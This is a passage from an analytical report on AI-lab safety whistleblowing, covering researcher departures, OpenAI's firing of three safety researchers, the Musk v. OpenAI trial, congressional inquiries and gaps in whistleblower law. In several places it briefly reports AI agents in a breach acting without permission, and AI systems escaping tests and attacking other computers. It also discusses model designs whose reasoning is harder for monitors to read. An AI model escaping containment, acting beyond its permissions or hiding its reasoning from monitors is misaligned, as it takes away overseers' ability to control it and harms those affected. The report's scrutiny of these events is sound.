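Robinson published his essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, the week he left OpenAI. His central charge, that the company hurries from launch to launch without enough care, is hard to prove for the reasons given earlier. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes more of the argument behind it. Robinson thinks OpenAI's approach to safety starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, and that this habit served its leaders well in business. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* gives the next step in the argument, which is that releasing a system and then repairing it accepts some failures by design, and each failure could do more damage as the systems become more capable.

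He asked AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise of other fields, and The Indian Express names nuclear power and aviation as his models. He also asked them not to build much more capable systems until new science lets them tell whether a model will behave safely when nobody is watching it.

OpenAI replied that it pauses when it needs to, and that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The claim about pauses had good support, since the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week. But it did so after its agents had caused trouble, and Robinson's complaint was that OpenAI acts after the failure. Neither the evaluators nor the monitoring would provide the new science he requested.

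Robinson oversaw the kind of safety reports in which Adler had looked for promised tests and found none, so he may know whether OpenAI ran those tests without reporting them. His essay is only about 1,270 words long and argues mainly about culture, and his confidentiality agreement may well have kept him from saying more.

He described himself as one of a "parade of former colleagues" and said he agreed with others who had recently left. His case, like Coxon's, is some evidence that one public departure makes the next one easier. However, his agreement corroborates their claims only if he saw the same events himself.

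### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Two days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions.

The three had argued inside the company for keeping AI reasoning readable. Since late 2024 OpenAI has sold models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, and people can read those notes to catch a model misbehaving. OpenAI's researchers used them to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The three feared that new designs would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down.

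In the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar one. According to Hindustan Times, Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

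Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the breach, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's workplace chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He also says he had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property.

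The events then ran in this order:

1. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused".
2. Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.
3. Later in September security investigators called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him.
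4. On the phones, the investigators saw that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to delete messages automatically.
5. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.
6. On 8 October the three published an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees.
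7. On 9 October OpenAI defended the dismissals in public.

The letter came a week after the dismissals, so it can't have been the reason for them. If OpenAI was retaliating, it was for what the three had said inside the company or to outside researchers.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its 9 October statement, which Financial Express reproduces, the company wrote that it had uncovered a breach of trust going beyond what the letter described. It said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and that raising concerns had played no part. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was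 not the only reason. The company generally keeps employment matters private and did not say which sensitive information it meant.

The three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also deny being the source for The Information's article and say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters.

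Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post, which says that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* describes a post in which he said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interest. Both men say leaders also cited their disappearing messages, which Korbak calls ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley.

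Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail. She says she had once needed that access for work, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake, which she reported at once.

OpenAI's explanation of Wang's dismissal is unclear. Its first statement accused the three of breaking rules on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, but the spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. Both statements can be true if OpenAI objected to what Wang did with the information. She says she shared none of it, and OpenAI has not publicly said what she did wrong.

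Both sides agree that Korbak used Signal to talk to an outside researcher, that OpenAI had not approved the app, and that the company knew he was talking to METR. They disagree about what the messages contained and why OpenAI acted. Balesni's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt would support his account if it was given in writing. A dated policy that banned Signal for such work, and evidence that OpenAI had enforced it against other people, would support the company's. Some of the messages may no longer exist, which would make it harder for whichever side is telling the truth to prove its account.

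The episode resembles one in spring 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, after another leak inquiry. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what information the company thought they had leaked. In both years OpenAI cited secrecy, and people who had argued for more caution lost their jobs. That pattern would appear if OpenAI used leak inquiries to remove critics, but also if safety researchers broke secrecy rules more often than other staff because their work depends on talking to outside groups such as METR.

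None of the three had publicly alleged a safety shortcut before they were fired, and their letter is mostly about what OpenAI should do next. In it, they ask the company to bring in outside safety auditors as promised, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, a research leader said so on 7 October, before the three went public.

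The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to shut out METR. OpenAI did not shut it out completely. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

They also warned of a chilling effect. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a count of internal reports before and after 1 October. But the fear would be reasonable. An employee at OpenAI could see that the main contact for an approved outside investigation had lost his job over how he communicated with the investigators, without knowing which messages OpenAI considered unacceptable. Korbak has asked AI companies to write clear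 rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would help whether or not OpenAI treated him fairly.

The Axios report in November shows that people at one or both companies were still talking to the press. Its sources were anonymous, and no figures show how many of them worked at OpenAI, so staff may nonetheless have been frightened.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic staff

Zarkesh left Anthropic around late August after nearly two years there, having risen to lead a team that built internal research tools. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own good intentions has made it less careful.

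Anthropic's staff think the company is more likely than its rivals to develop AI safely. If they are right, keeping Anthropic ahead is good for the world, so a safety rule that slows the company down has a moral downside as well as a commercial one. That makes weakening the rule easier to justify. Zarkesh says he was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that might leave Anthropic behind.

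Zarkesh gives two examples that outsiders can check. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to unilaterally pause developing more capable models under certain conditions. It also decided to end "zero data retention", under which it keeps no record of what some business customers send to its models, and then reversed that decision. Zarkesh counts the reversal as a safety retreat, presumably because stored conversations help detect misuse.

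Neither example is a safety shortcut. Anthropic changed its promises openly, and Zarkesh does not say that the company broke a promise still in force. The public record confirms that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, but it can't confirm that competition was the reason. That claim rests on Zarkesh's account of how the company made decisions, without minutes or messages to support it.

He also credits Anthropic, his former employer, with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run, and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. These steps set a company back against its competitors, and they count against the simplest version of Coxon's charge. At least one of them, the deal that gave METR staff broad access to Anthropic's systems, came after Coxon resigned. It also followed the Hugging Face breach and the July letter, so nobody can say how much Coxon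 contributed to it.

Zarkesh writes that he did not grasp the extent of his own "motivated reasoning" until he had left, and that it was painful to consider that work he was proud of might have done harm. Most accounts of why employees keep quiet focus instead on money, contracts and the threat of dismissal. An employee in Zarkesh's state of mind might see a promise weakened and sincerely think it was for the best, and better legal protection would not lead that person to report it. This is one man's description of his own mind, but it suggests that silence at a company with a strong sense of mission is poor evidence that all is well.

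### Earlier departures and other companies

Two resignations in February had already drawn attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research team on safeguards, wrote that the "world is in peril" and that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and it contains nothing that an outsider could investigate. Landymore also points out that such letters often advertise the writer's next venture, though that seems unlikely here because Sharma planned to study poetry.

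In the same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* summarises her worry that advertisers could exploit what people tell a chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs. Altman had called advertisements a "last resort" in 2024. Hitzig was objecting to a publicly known business decision that OpenAI's safety framework does not prohibit.

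In April The New Yorker published a long investigation of OpenAI that relied on documents from its earlier years. Tech Brew reports that these included memos by Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked there. The magazine alleged that Sam Altman had repeatedly neglected safety commitments he championed in public. Notes written at the time are better evidence than memories years later, but they still give only the writer's view, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest rival. At least part of the record was already public in May 2024, when Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* mentioned that Sutskever reportedly kept a list of 20 occasions on which he thought Altman had misled executives. Asked why so many safety researchers had left, Altman said his "vibes don't really fit with a lot of this traditional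 A.I.-safety stuff", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

There are far fewer well-documented cases from Google, Meta and xAI. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* includes xAI in a wave of departures over safety and speed, but the named examples with a clear complaint come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their own AI had escaped from tests and attacked other computers. Because the companies announced this themselves, we can learn little from this about whether their staff had warned them.

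### The cases from 2024 to 2026 compared

The table covers claims by current or former staff, including those made public through journalists. "Independent" means the support does not depend on the person who made the claim, so an employer's admission counts.

| Case | Kind of claim | Record behind it | Employer's first response | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit agreements, May 2024 | Contracts that silenced former staff | Leaked contracts and signed company papers | Confirmed the clause, said it had never used it | Yes |
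| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety team short of promised computing power | His posts | Altman thanked him and agreed there was more to do | Partial, from anonymous sources |
| Kokotajlo on Bing, June 2024 | Release without proper testing | What colleagues believed | Microsoft denied it | None at the time |
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | Future risks and limits on speech | No documents attached | OpenAI defended its safety record | Yes on the contracts, none on the risks |
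| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, June 2024 | Weak security, and dismissal for saying so | His account | Denied that his concerns led to the dismissal | Partial on security, none on motive |
| GPT-4o tests, July 2024 | Required tests squeezed into a week | Three anonymous people | Denied cutting corners, admitted stress | Yes on the squeeze, disputed on completeness |
| Saunders, OpenAI, July 2024 | Pattern of rushed safety work | His memory | None on record | Indirect, from the GPT-4o case |
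| Shorter tests at OpenAI, April 2025 | Months of testing cut to days | Eight anonymous people | Said its tests were more efficient | Partial, from METR |
| Adler, OpenAI, April 2025 | Promised tests missing from reports | Published safety reports | Said no agreed method existed | Yes on the missing results |
| OpenAI safety executive, January 2026 | Dismissal after objecting to a launch | Her account | Denied a link, accused her of discrimination | None known |
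| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | Resignation letter | None on record | Too vague to check |
| Sutskever and Amodei papers, OpenAI, April 2026 | Neglected safety commitments | Memos and notes from the time | Altman said his "vibes" didn't fit | Partial, from two sets of notes |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Warning about the future | His posts | No immediate comment | Not possible for a forecast |
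| Hugging Face warnings, September 2026 | Thin monitoring and release pressure | E-mails that reporters saw | Said it takes concerns seriously and must move faster | Partial, from OpenAI's own reviews |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | Dismissal for safety work | Their accounts of conversations | Cited rules on sensitive information | None on motive |
| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Culture of haste | His experience of 12 launches | Said it pauses when it needs to | None on the culture |
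| Zarkesh, Anthropic, November 2026 | Promises weakened to stay ahead | Public policy changes | None on record | Yes on the changes, none on motive |

Most of the confirmed claims involved a specific document, length of time or promised quantity. Claims about culture were rarely confirmed, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its motive in any of the disputes over dismissals. Employers seldom denied the underlying event outright. More often, OpenAI accepted something close to the facts but disputed their importance, saying that it had never used the clause or that its tests had become faster.

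These patterns partly reflect how cases get into the table. Reporters can investigate a claim about a seven-day test more easily than a letter about values, so the vague claims may be true as often as the precise ones. Outsiders usually don't hear about concerns that a company fixes after an employee raises them, which makes employers look less responsive than they are. The table also leaves out people who saw a shortcut and stayed silent, which makes the companies look safer.

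OpenAI appears in 14 of the 17 rows and Anthropic in the other three. OpenAI may take more shortcuts than its rivals, but it has also had more public departures, and reporters have spent years building contacts among its staff. Zarkesh remarks that few people leave Anthropic, which by itself would leave fewer former employees free to criticise it. The years are also hard to compare. Five of the eight rows for 2026 date from after the Hugging Face breach, when journalists were looking for such stories, so the rise in cases can't show that employees had become more willing to speak.

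## Sworn testimony, court files and official inquiries

OpenAI holds the records that might show why it dismissed people who had raised concerns. Courts and some official bodies can order a company to hand over such records and make people answer questions about them under oath. But many of the officials who have questioned AI developers lacked that power.

### What an oath adds

A former employee who posts a false claim on X risks a lawsuit and some embarrassment, but one who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters to the case commits the crime of perjury. Prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges. Because an honest mistake isn't perjury, an oath does more to discourage deliberate lies than to prevent errors of memory.

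In cross-examination, the other side's lawyer can test a witness's memory by asking whether they saw an event or only heard about it, and can also ask what they stand to gain. Documents often help more, because people usually wrote them before there was a dispute to win. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's relevant e-mails, messages and notes before trial, in a stage called discovery. A confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from answering in court, so a former employee may be able to testify about things they could not tell a reporter.

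Court records still have large gaps. Most civil suits end before trial. When the two sides settle, nobody rules on the facts, and the terms often require silence. A judge can seal files that contain trade secrets, which in an AI case might include test results. Even open testimony covers only what the lawyers chose to ask, so a witness who saw a safety shortcut may never get to mention it if it doesn't bear on the legal claim.

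### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee heard testimony from four former insiders of AI companies. William Saunders had been a research engineer at OpenAI, and Helen Toner had been a member of the OpenAI board that removed Altman for a few days in November 2023. Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google and David Evan Harris at Meta.

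Saunders was more specific before the senators than in his podcast interview two months earlier. He said that for long periods OpenAI's security had weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He had used these systems himself, and his claim could be checked against access logs or a security audit. It resembles Aschenbrenner's complaint about weak security, but both men had worked on superalignment and may have formed their view together. Saunders also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour in testing, again without naming a launch. Toner said her time on the board had taught her how fragile a company's internal safeguards are when money is at stake.

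OpenAI had no witness at the hearing and no lawyer to question Saunders. The senators were mainly interested in what rules to write, so they had little reason to press him on which weaknesses he meant or how long they lasted. The subcommittee made no finding on whether he was right.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed a charitable purpose by turning a non-profit into a business. By then he owned a competitor, xAI. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Safety was an issue in the case because Musk argued that safe development was part of the mission OpenAI had abandoned.

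A year earlier, in April 2025, twelve former employees, including Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo and Rosie Campbell, asked the judge to accept an amicus brief, a written argument from people who are not parties to the case. Another of the twelve, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. That makes a financial motive unlikely in his case. But nobody cross-examines the people who submit a brief, and a judge is free to ignore it.

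The trial itself produced far more. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) describes hundreds of pages of private e-mails, text messages and meeting notes among the evidence, including Brockman's personal diaries, which no reporter could have forced him to hand over.

#### Murati and the deployment safety board

On 6 May the jury watched a recorded deposition (sworn questioning before trial) of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). After Altman spoke to her, she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel,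 according to The Verge's report, as copied on the site TechYes.

If Murati is right, Altman misreported legal advice about a safety step. That doesn't show anyone skipped the step, because she might have caught the error in time and sent the model to the safety board. She seems to have learned the lawyers' view from Kwon, and Altman may have misunderstood him. A message Kwon wrote at the time would corroborate her account, and dated minutes of the safety board would show whether it reviewed the model before launch.

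Murati called her criticism "completely management related". This makes her slightly more credible, since a witness trying to damage OpenAI's safety record could have gone further, but she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. He asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, to assume several things, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. This is presumably the episode Murati described. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Courts let lawyers ask experts hypothetical questions like this, but Schizer's answer is evidence only of what a board should do, not that Altman acted as Molo described. Musk's side had hired Schizer at $1,500 an hour,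 and he estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 by then.

Altman took the stand on 12 May, and Molo confronted him with former colleagues' accusations of dishonesty. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. In those answers, he neither admitted nor denied the conversation that Murati described.

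Altman did make a concession on another matter under cross-examination. Molo suggested that he had misled the Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in OpenAI, and Tech Brew reports that Altman acknowledged an indirect stake through an investment by Y Combinator, a start-up incubator. His Senate testimony was also sworn, but the senators were not opponents with a reason to challenge it. When Molo tried to introduce The New Yorker's profile of Altman, the judge stopped him. Courts generally want testimony from the sources themselves, whom a magazine can quote without naming.

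#### Other former insiders

Tasha McCauley, who resigned from the board after Altman's return in November 2023, said in her deposition that the directors "had real doubts" about trusting what he told them. Ilya Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman before the board removed him. Murati, McCauley and Sutskever are only partly independent witnesses to the same behaviour, because Sutskever had said in an earlier deposition in the case that much of the material in his memo to the board came from Murati.

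TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* adds that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of the red flags that led to Altman's removal. Kokotajlo's 2024 claim about Bing seems to concern the same release. If so, the directors took the matter seriously, and his claim was better founded than it first looked.

Rosie Campbell, who had signed the 2025 brief, gave the most detailed testimony of any former safety employee about how OpenAI had changed. She said the company had shifted its focus from research toward products during her years there. At the end of 2024 she learned that it would dissolve her team, which worked on preparing for AGI. She could have looked for another job at OpenAI but saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. These changes would count as a safety shortcut only if OpenAI had promised to keep the team.

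Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell said that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That was awkward for Musk, but it doesn't show that OpenAI followed its own rules.

Most people know this testimony only through press reports, which sometimes contain mistakes. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Murati said Altman was "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said this about Musk. Her complaints in the other reports are all about Altman, so Bloomberg is probably wrong. Piedmont Exedra reports that Campbell heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband the superalignment team, but OpenAI had already done so in May of that year. The transcript would show whether she or the reporter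 got this wrong.

#### What the court decided

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict as her own and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. Appeals specialist Raffi Melkonian told Gulf News that jury verdicts are "very hard" to overturn (*Statute of limitations*, 2026).

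The law gave Musk three years to sue. According to *Elon Musk loses OpenAI trial after jury says he waited too long* (Thubron, 2026), the jurors had to decide only whether he had known enough about OpenAI's turn towards profit more than three years before he went to court. They did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, whether Altman misled Murati, or whether any model went without a review, so Musk was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that the jury had found the suit to be an "after-the-fact contrivance", which overstates the verdict.

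Even if Musk had won, the case might have settled little about safety. His claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a court could have upheld both without deciding whether a particular safety test was long enough.

The trial did not immediately turn Congress's attention to the safety evidence. While it was under way, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business and asked for the company's policies on conflicts of interest.

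### Other lawsuits filed in 2026

A former xAI engineer filed a suit in June that could test an employer's motive more directly. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok. No court has tested these allegations. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that he now heads a think tank on AI safety, so the case also helps his present work. If the suit reaches discovery, xAI will probably have to produce the messages in which managers discussed firing him, but the public may never see them if the two sides settle first.

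In November four advocacy groups filed suit in a San Francisco court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They want an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business conduct. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face breach and other incidents in which AI agents acted without permission.

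In that opening case, the groups cite press reports for the incidents and quote the developers themselves on the danger, rather than relying on former staff. One source is Anthropic's filing for a share sale, in which the company told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. A company faces legal liability for misleading investors in such a filing, which makes the warning harder to dismiss than a departing researcher's forecast.

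Former employees could matter more later. The incidents show that AI agents got out, but not what managers knew beforehand. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could take sworn testimony from the people who ran the tests.

### The 2024 complaint to the SEC and the senators' letters

In July 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and rewards people who report violations to it, received a seven-page letter from OpenAI workers, according to NM Political Report's *Luján, others, request info on OpenAI allegations*. The workers said that OpenAI's severance, non-disclosure and employment agreements were illegal and could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators. They had also filed a formal complaint. Reporting to the SEC made them whistleblowers in the legal sense, unlike most of the people in the earlier cases.

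OpenAI answered that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. This answer did not cover the confidentiality agreements, which staff might think forbid them from giving documents to a regulator.

The SEC can subpoena records once it opens a formal investigation, and it can impose fines. It usually keeps its investigations confidential, and no action against OpenAI over the agreements appears to be public. The agency may have found nothing, accepted the company's corrections, or never looked into the matter.

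Later that month, five senators (Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King) wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI was meeting its public safety commitments and how it measured its own progress. They wanted answers by 13 August. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) traces the letter to press reports, some based on former employees' accounts, about the departures of safety researchers, the 2023 hack and the week of tests on GPT-4o. OpenAI then posted several statements on X about its safety committee, its framework and its exit contracts. The Decoder thought these were possibly a response, though in public posts OpenAI could choose which questions to answer.

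On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, sent a letter of his own. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that he cited the SEC complaint and the GPT-4o story. His staff had asked OpenAI twice in July for its past and current employment agreements and had received none. The letter set a deadline of 15 August, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

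OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that in May the company had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees". The May memo, however, left mutual clauses in force. The contracts Grassley wanted would have shown which version was accurate and whether the older agreements made an exception for regulators.

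Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman, and their footnotes cite The New York Times' report on the OpenAI insiders and news coverage of Altman's removal. The disclosures gave these legislators good questions to ask, but none of them could issue a subpoena alone, so OpenAI could decide how much to answer.

### Inquiries after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July 2026, and Congress responded before any employee's account reached the press. On 3 August Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the senior Republican and Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked for a briefing. *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) lists the points the two wanted OpenAI to cover, including why it had not noticed the activity sooner.

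A week later, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other members of Congress asked OpenAI for the logs of the breach (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). In the text his office published, the members also ask whether OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default, which comes close to what the two employees had warned about. On the same day, House Democrats urged Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the companies' chief executives.

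OpenAI replied on 31 August. According to the follow-up letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office, OpenAI cited a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports and the assessments by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI also wrote that its engineers were building ways to shut AI systems down automatically, The Next Web (2026) reported. Casar called the response "insufficient" because it did not include the logs.

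In *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, released by his office, Sen. Richard Blumenthal requested records about the agents' behaviour after New York Times reporting on the breach. He also made the request because he objected to steps OpenAI had reportedly taken to limit independent scrutiny.

#### The letter of 29 October

The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers prompted the next letter. Casar responded that it looked as if the company was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand transparency, according to Common Dreams. He sent the letter on 29 October with 19 other House Democrats.

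*Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes 11 sets of questions with a deadline of 13 November. The House members asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and they wanted the pause on its most capable models to last until there was independent oversight.

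The answers to these questions could show whether OpenAI enforces its rules evenly. The company could reasonably decline to publish some of them, since they concern named people and possibly trade secrets. It could share those answers in a confidential briefing, but that would not inform the public. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

The members also pointed out that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about monitoring. OpenAI did not strictly have to mention them when answering about monitoring, but their warnings were directly relevant. The lawmakers knew of the omission only because employees had since spoken to The New York Times.

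#### The New York City hearing and the federal inquiry

The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks on 5 October, the television station KSAT reported. Witnesses included developers' representatives and recently departed employees. Council committees can subpoena witnesses and take testimony under oath, but a city has little authority over how a company in California trains its models. It is hard to identify what prompted the hearing. Councils normally plan hearings well ahead, so the dismissals of 1 October were probably too late to be the cause, though the breach and Coxon's resignation both came early enough. The hearing gave former staff another public platform, but no binding measure appears to have followed.

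The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has stronger powers. It can demand documents and sworn answers and ask a court to enforce the demand. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so something other than the breach may have prompted it. The agency has not made the cause public.

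| Inquiry | Trigger | Power to compel answers | Deadline | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the SEC, July 2024 | Disclosure | Subpoena in a formal investigation | None known | OpenAI said it had removed non-disparagement terms | No public action |
| Five senators, July 2024 | Disclosures and press reports | None as individuals | 13 August | Statements on X, possibly in response | No finding |
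| Grassley, August 2024 | SEC complaint and GPT-4o report | None alone | 15 August | OpenAI said staff could go to any agency | Contracts still missing when he wrote |
| Senate hearing, September 2024 | Disclosures | Subpoena by committee | None | OpenAI did not testify | No finding |
| Ogles and Ramirez, August 2026 | Incident | Subpoena by committee | None known | None public | No finding |
| Casar and 28 members, August 2026 | Incident | None | None known | Mostly published material | Logs not released |
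| FTC, confirmed September 2026 | Unclear | Legal demands that courts enforce | Not public | Not public | No public action |
| New York City Council, October 2026 | Unclear | Subpoena by committee | None | Developers sent witnesses | No binding measure known |
| Twenty House Democrats, October 2026 | Disclosure | None | 13 November | None public | Unresolved |

Republicans and Democrats responded jointly to the breach within two weeks, whereas only Democrats signed the October letter about the dismissals. Grassley's letter shows that disclosures can also interest Republicans, particularly when the complaint is that a company kept people from talking to the government. An incident leaves a victim and logs, so legislators can demand an explanation without taking an employee's side.

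The October letter may gain force in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have signalled oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and that Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas they would issue. Committee chairs hold most of the power to issue them, and some incoming chairs are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. A chair who took up Casar's questions could require OpenAI to produce its file on the three dismissals, and could call Korbak, Balesni and Wang to testify under oath.

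## What laws and company policies protect

When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Representative Casar accused it of "firing whistleblowers". In court, their protection would depend on whether a statute covers what they reported and whom they reported it to. Most people who have spoken publicly about AI companies would not qualify, usually because they spoke to the press.

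### Illegal conduct and dangerous conduct

Most older whistleblower laws protect only reports of law-breaking. They are therefore more likely to protect an accountant who reports forged invoices than an AI evaluator who reports that a company skipped a test it had promised to run but was not legally required to.

Sayidali and colleagues write that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person. Federal protections for private-sector workers cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them.

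Legislators can close this gap by protecting warnings about danger, whether or not anyone broke a law. They can also require companies to keep their safety promises, which would make skipping a promised test illegal. Someone who can prove only that a test was skipped has a strong case under a law about broken promises but a weak one under a law about danger, because a skipped test doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

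### California's two laws

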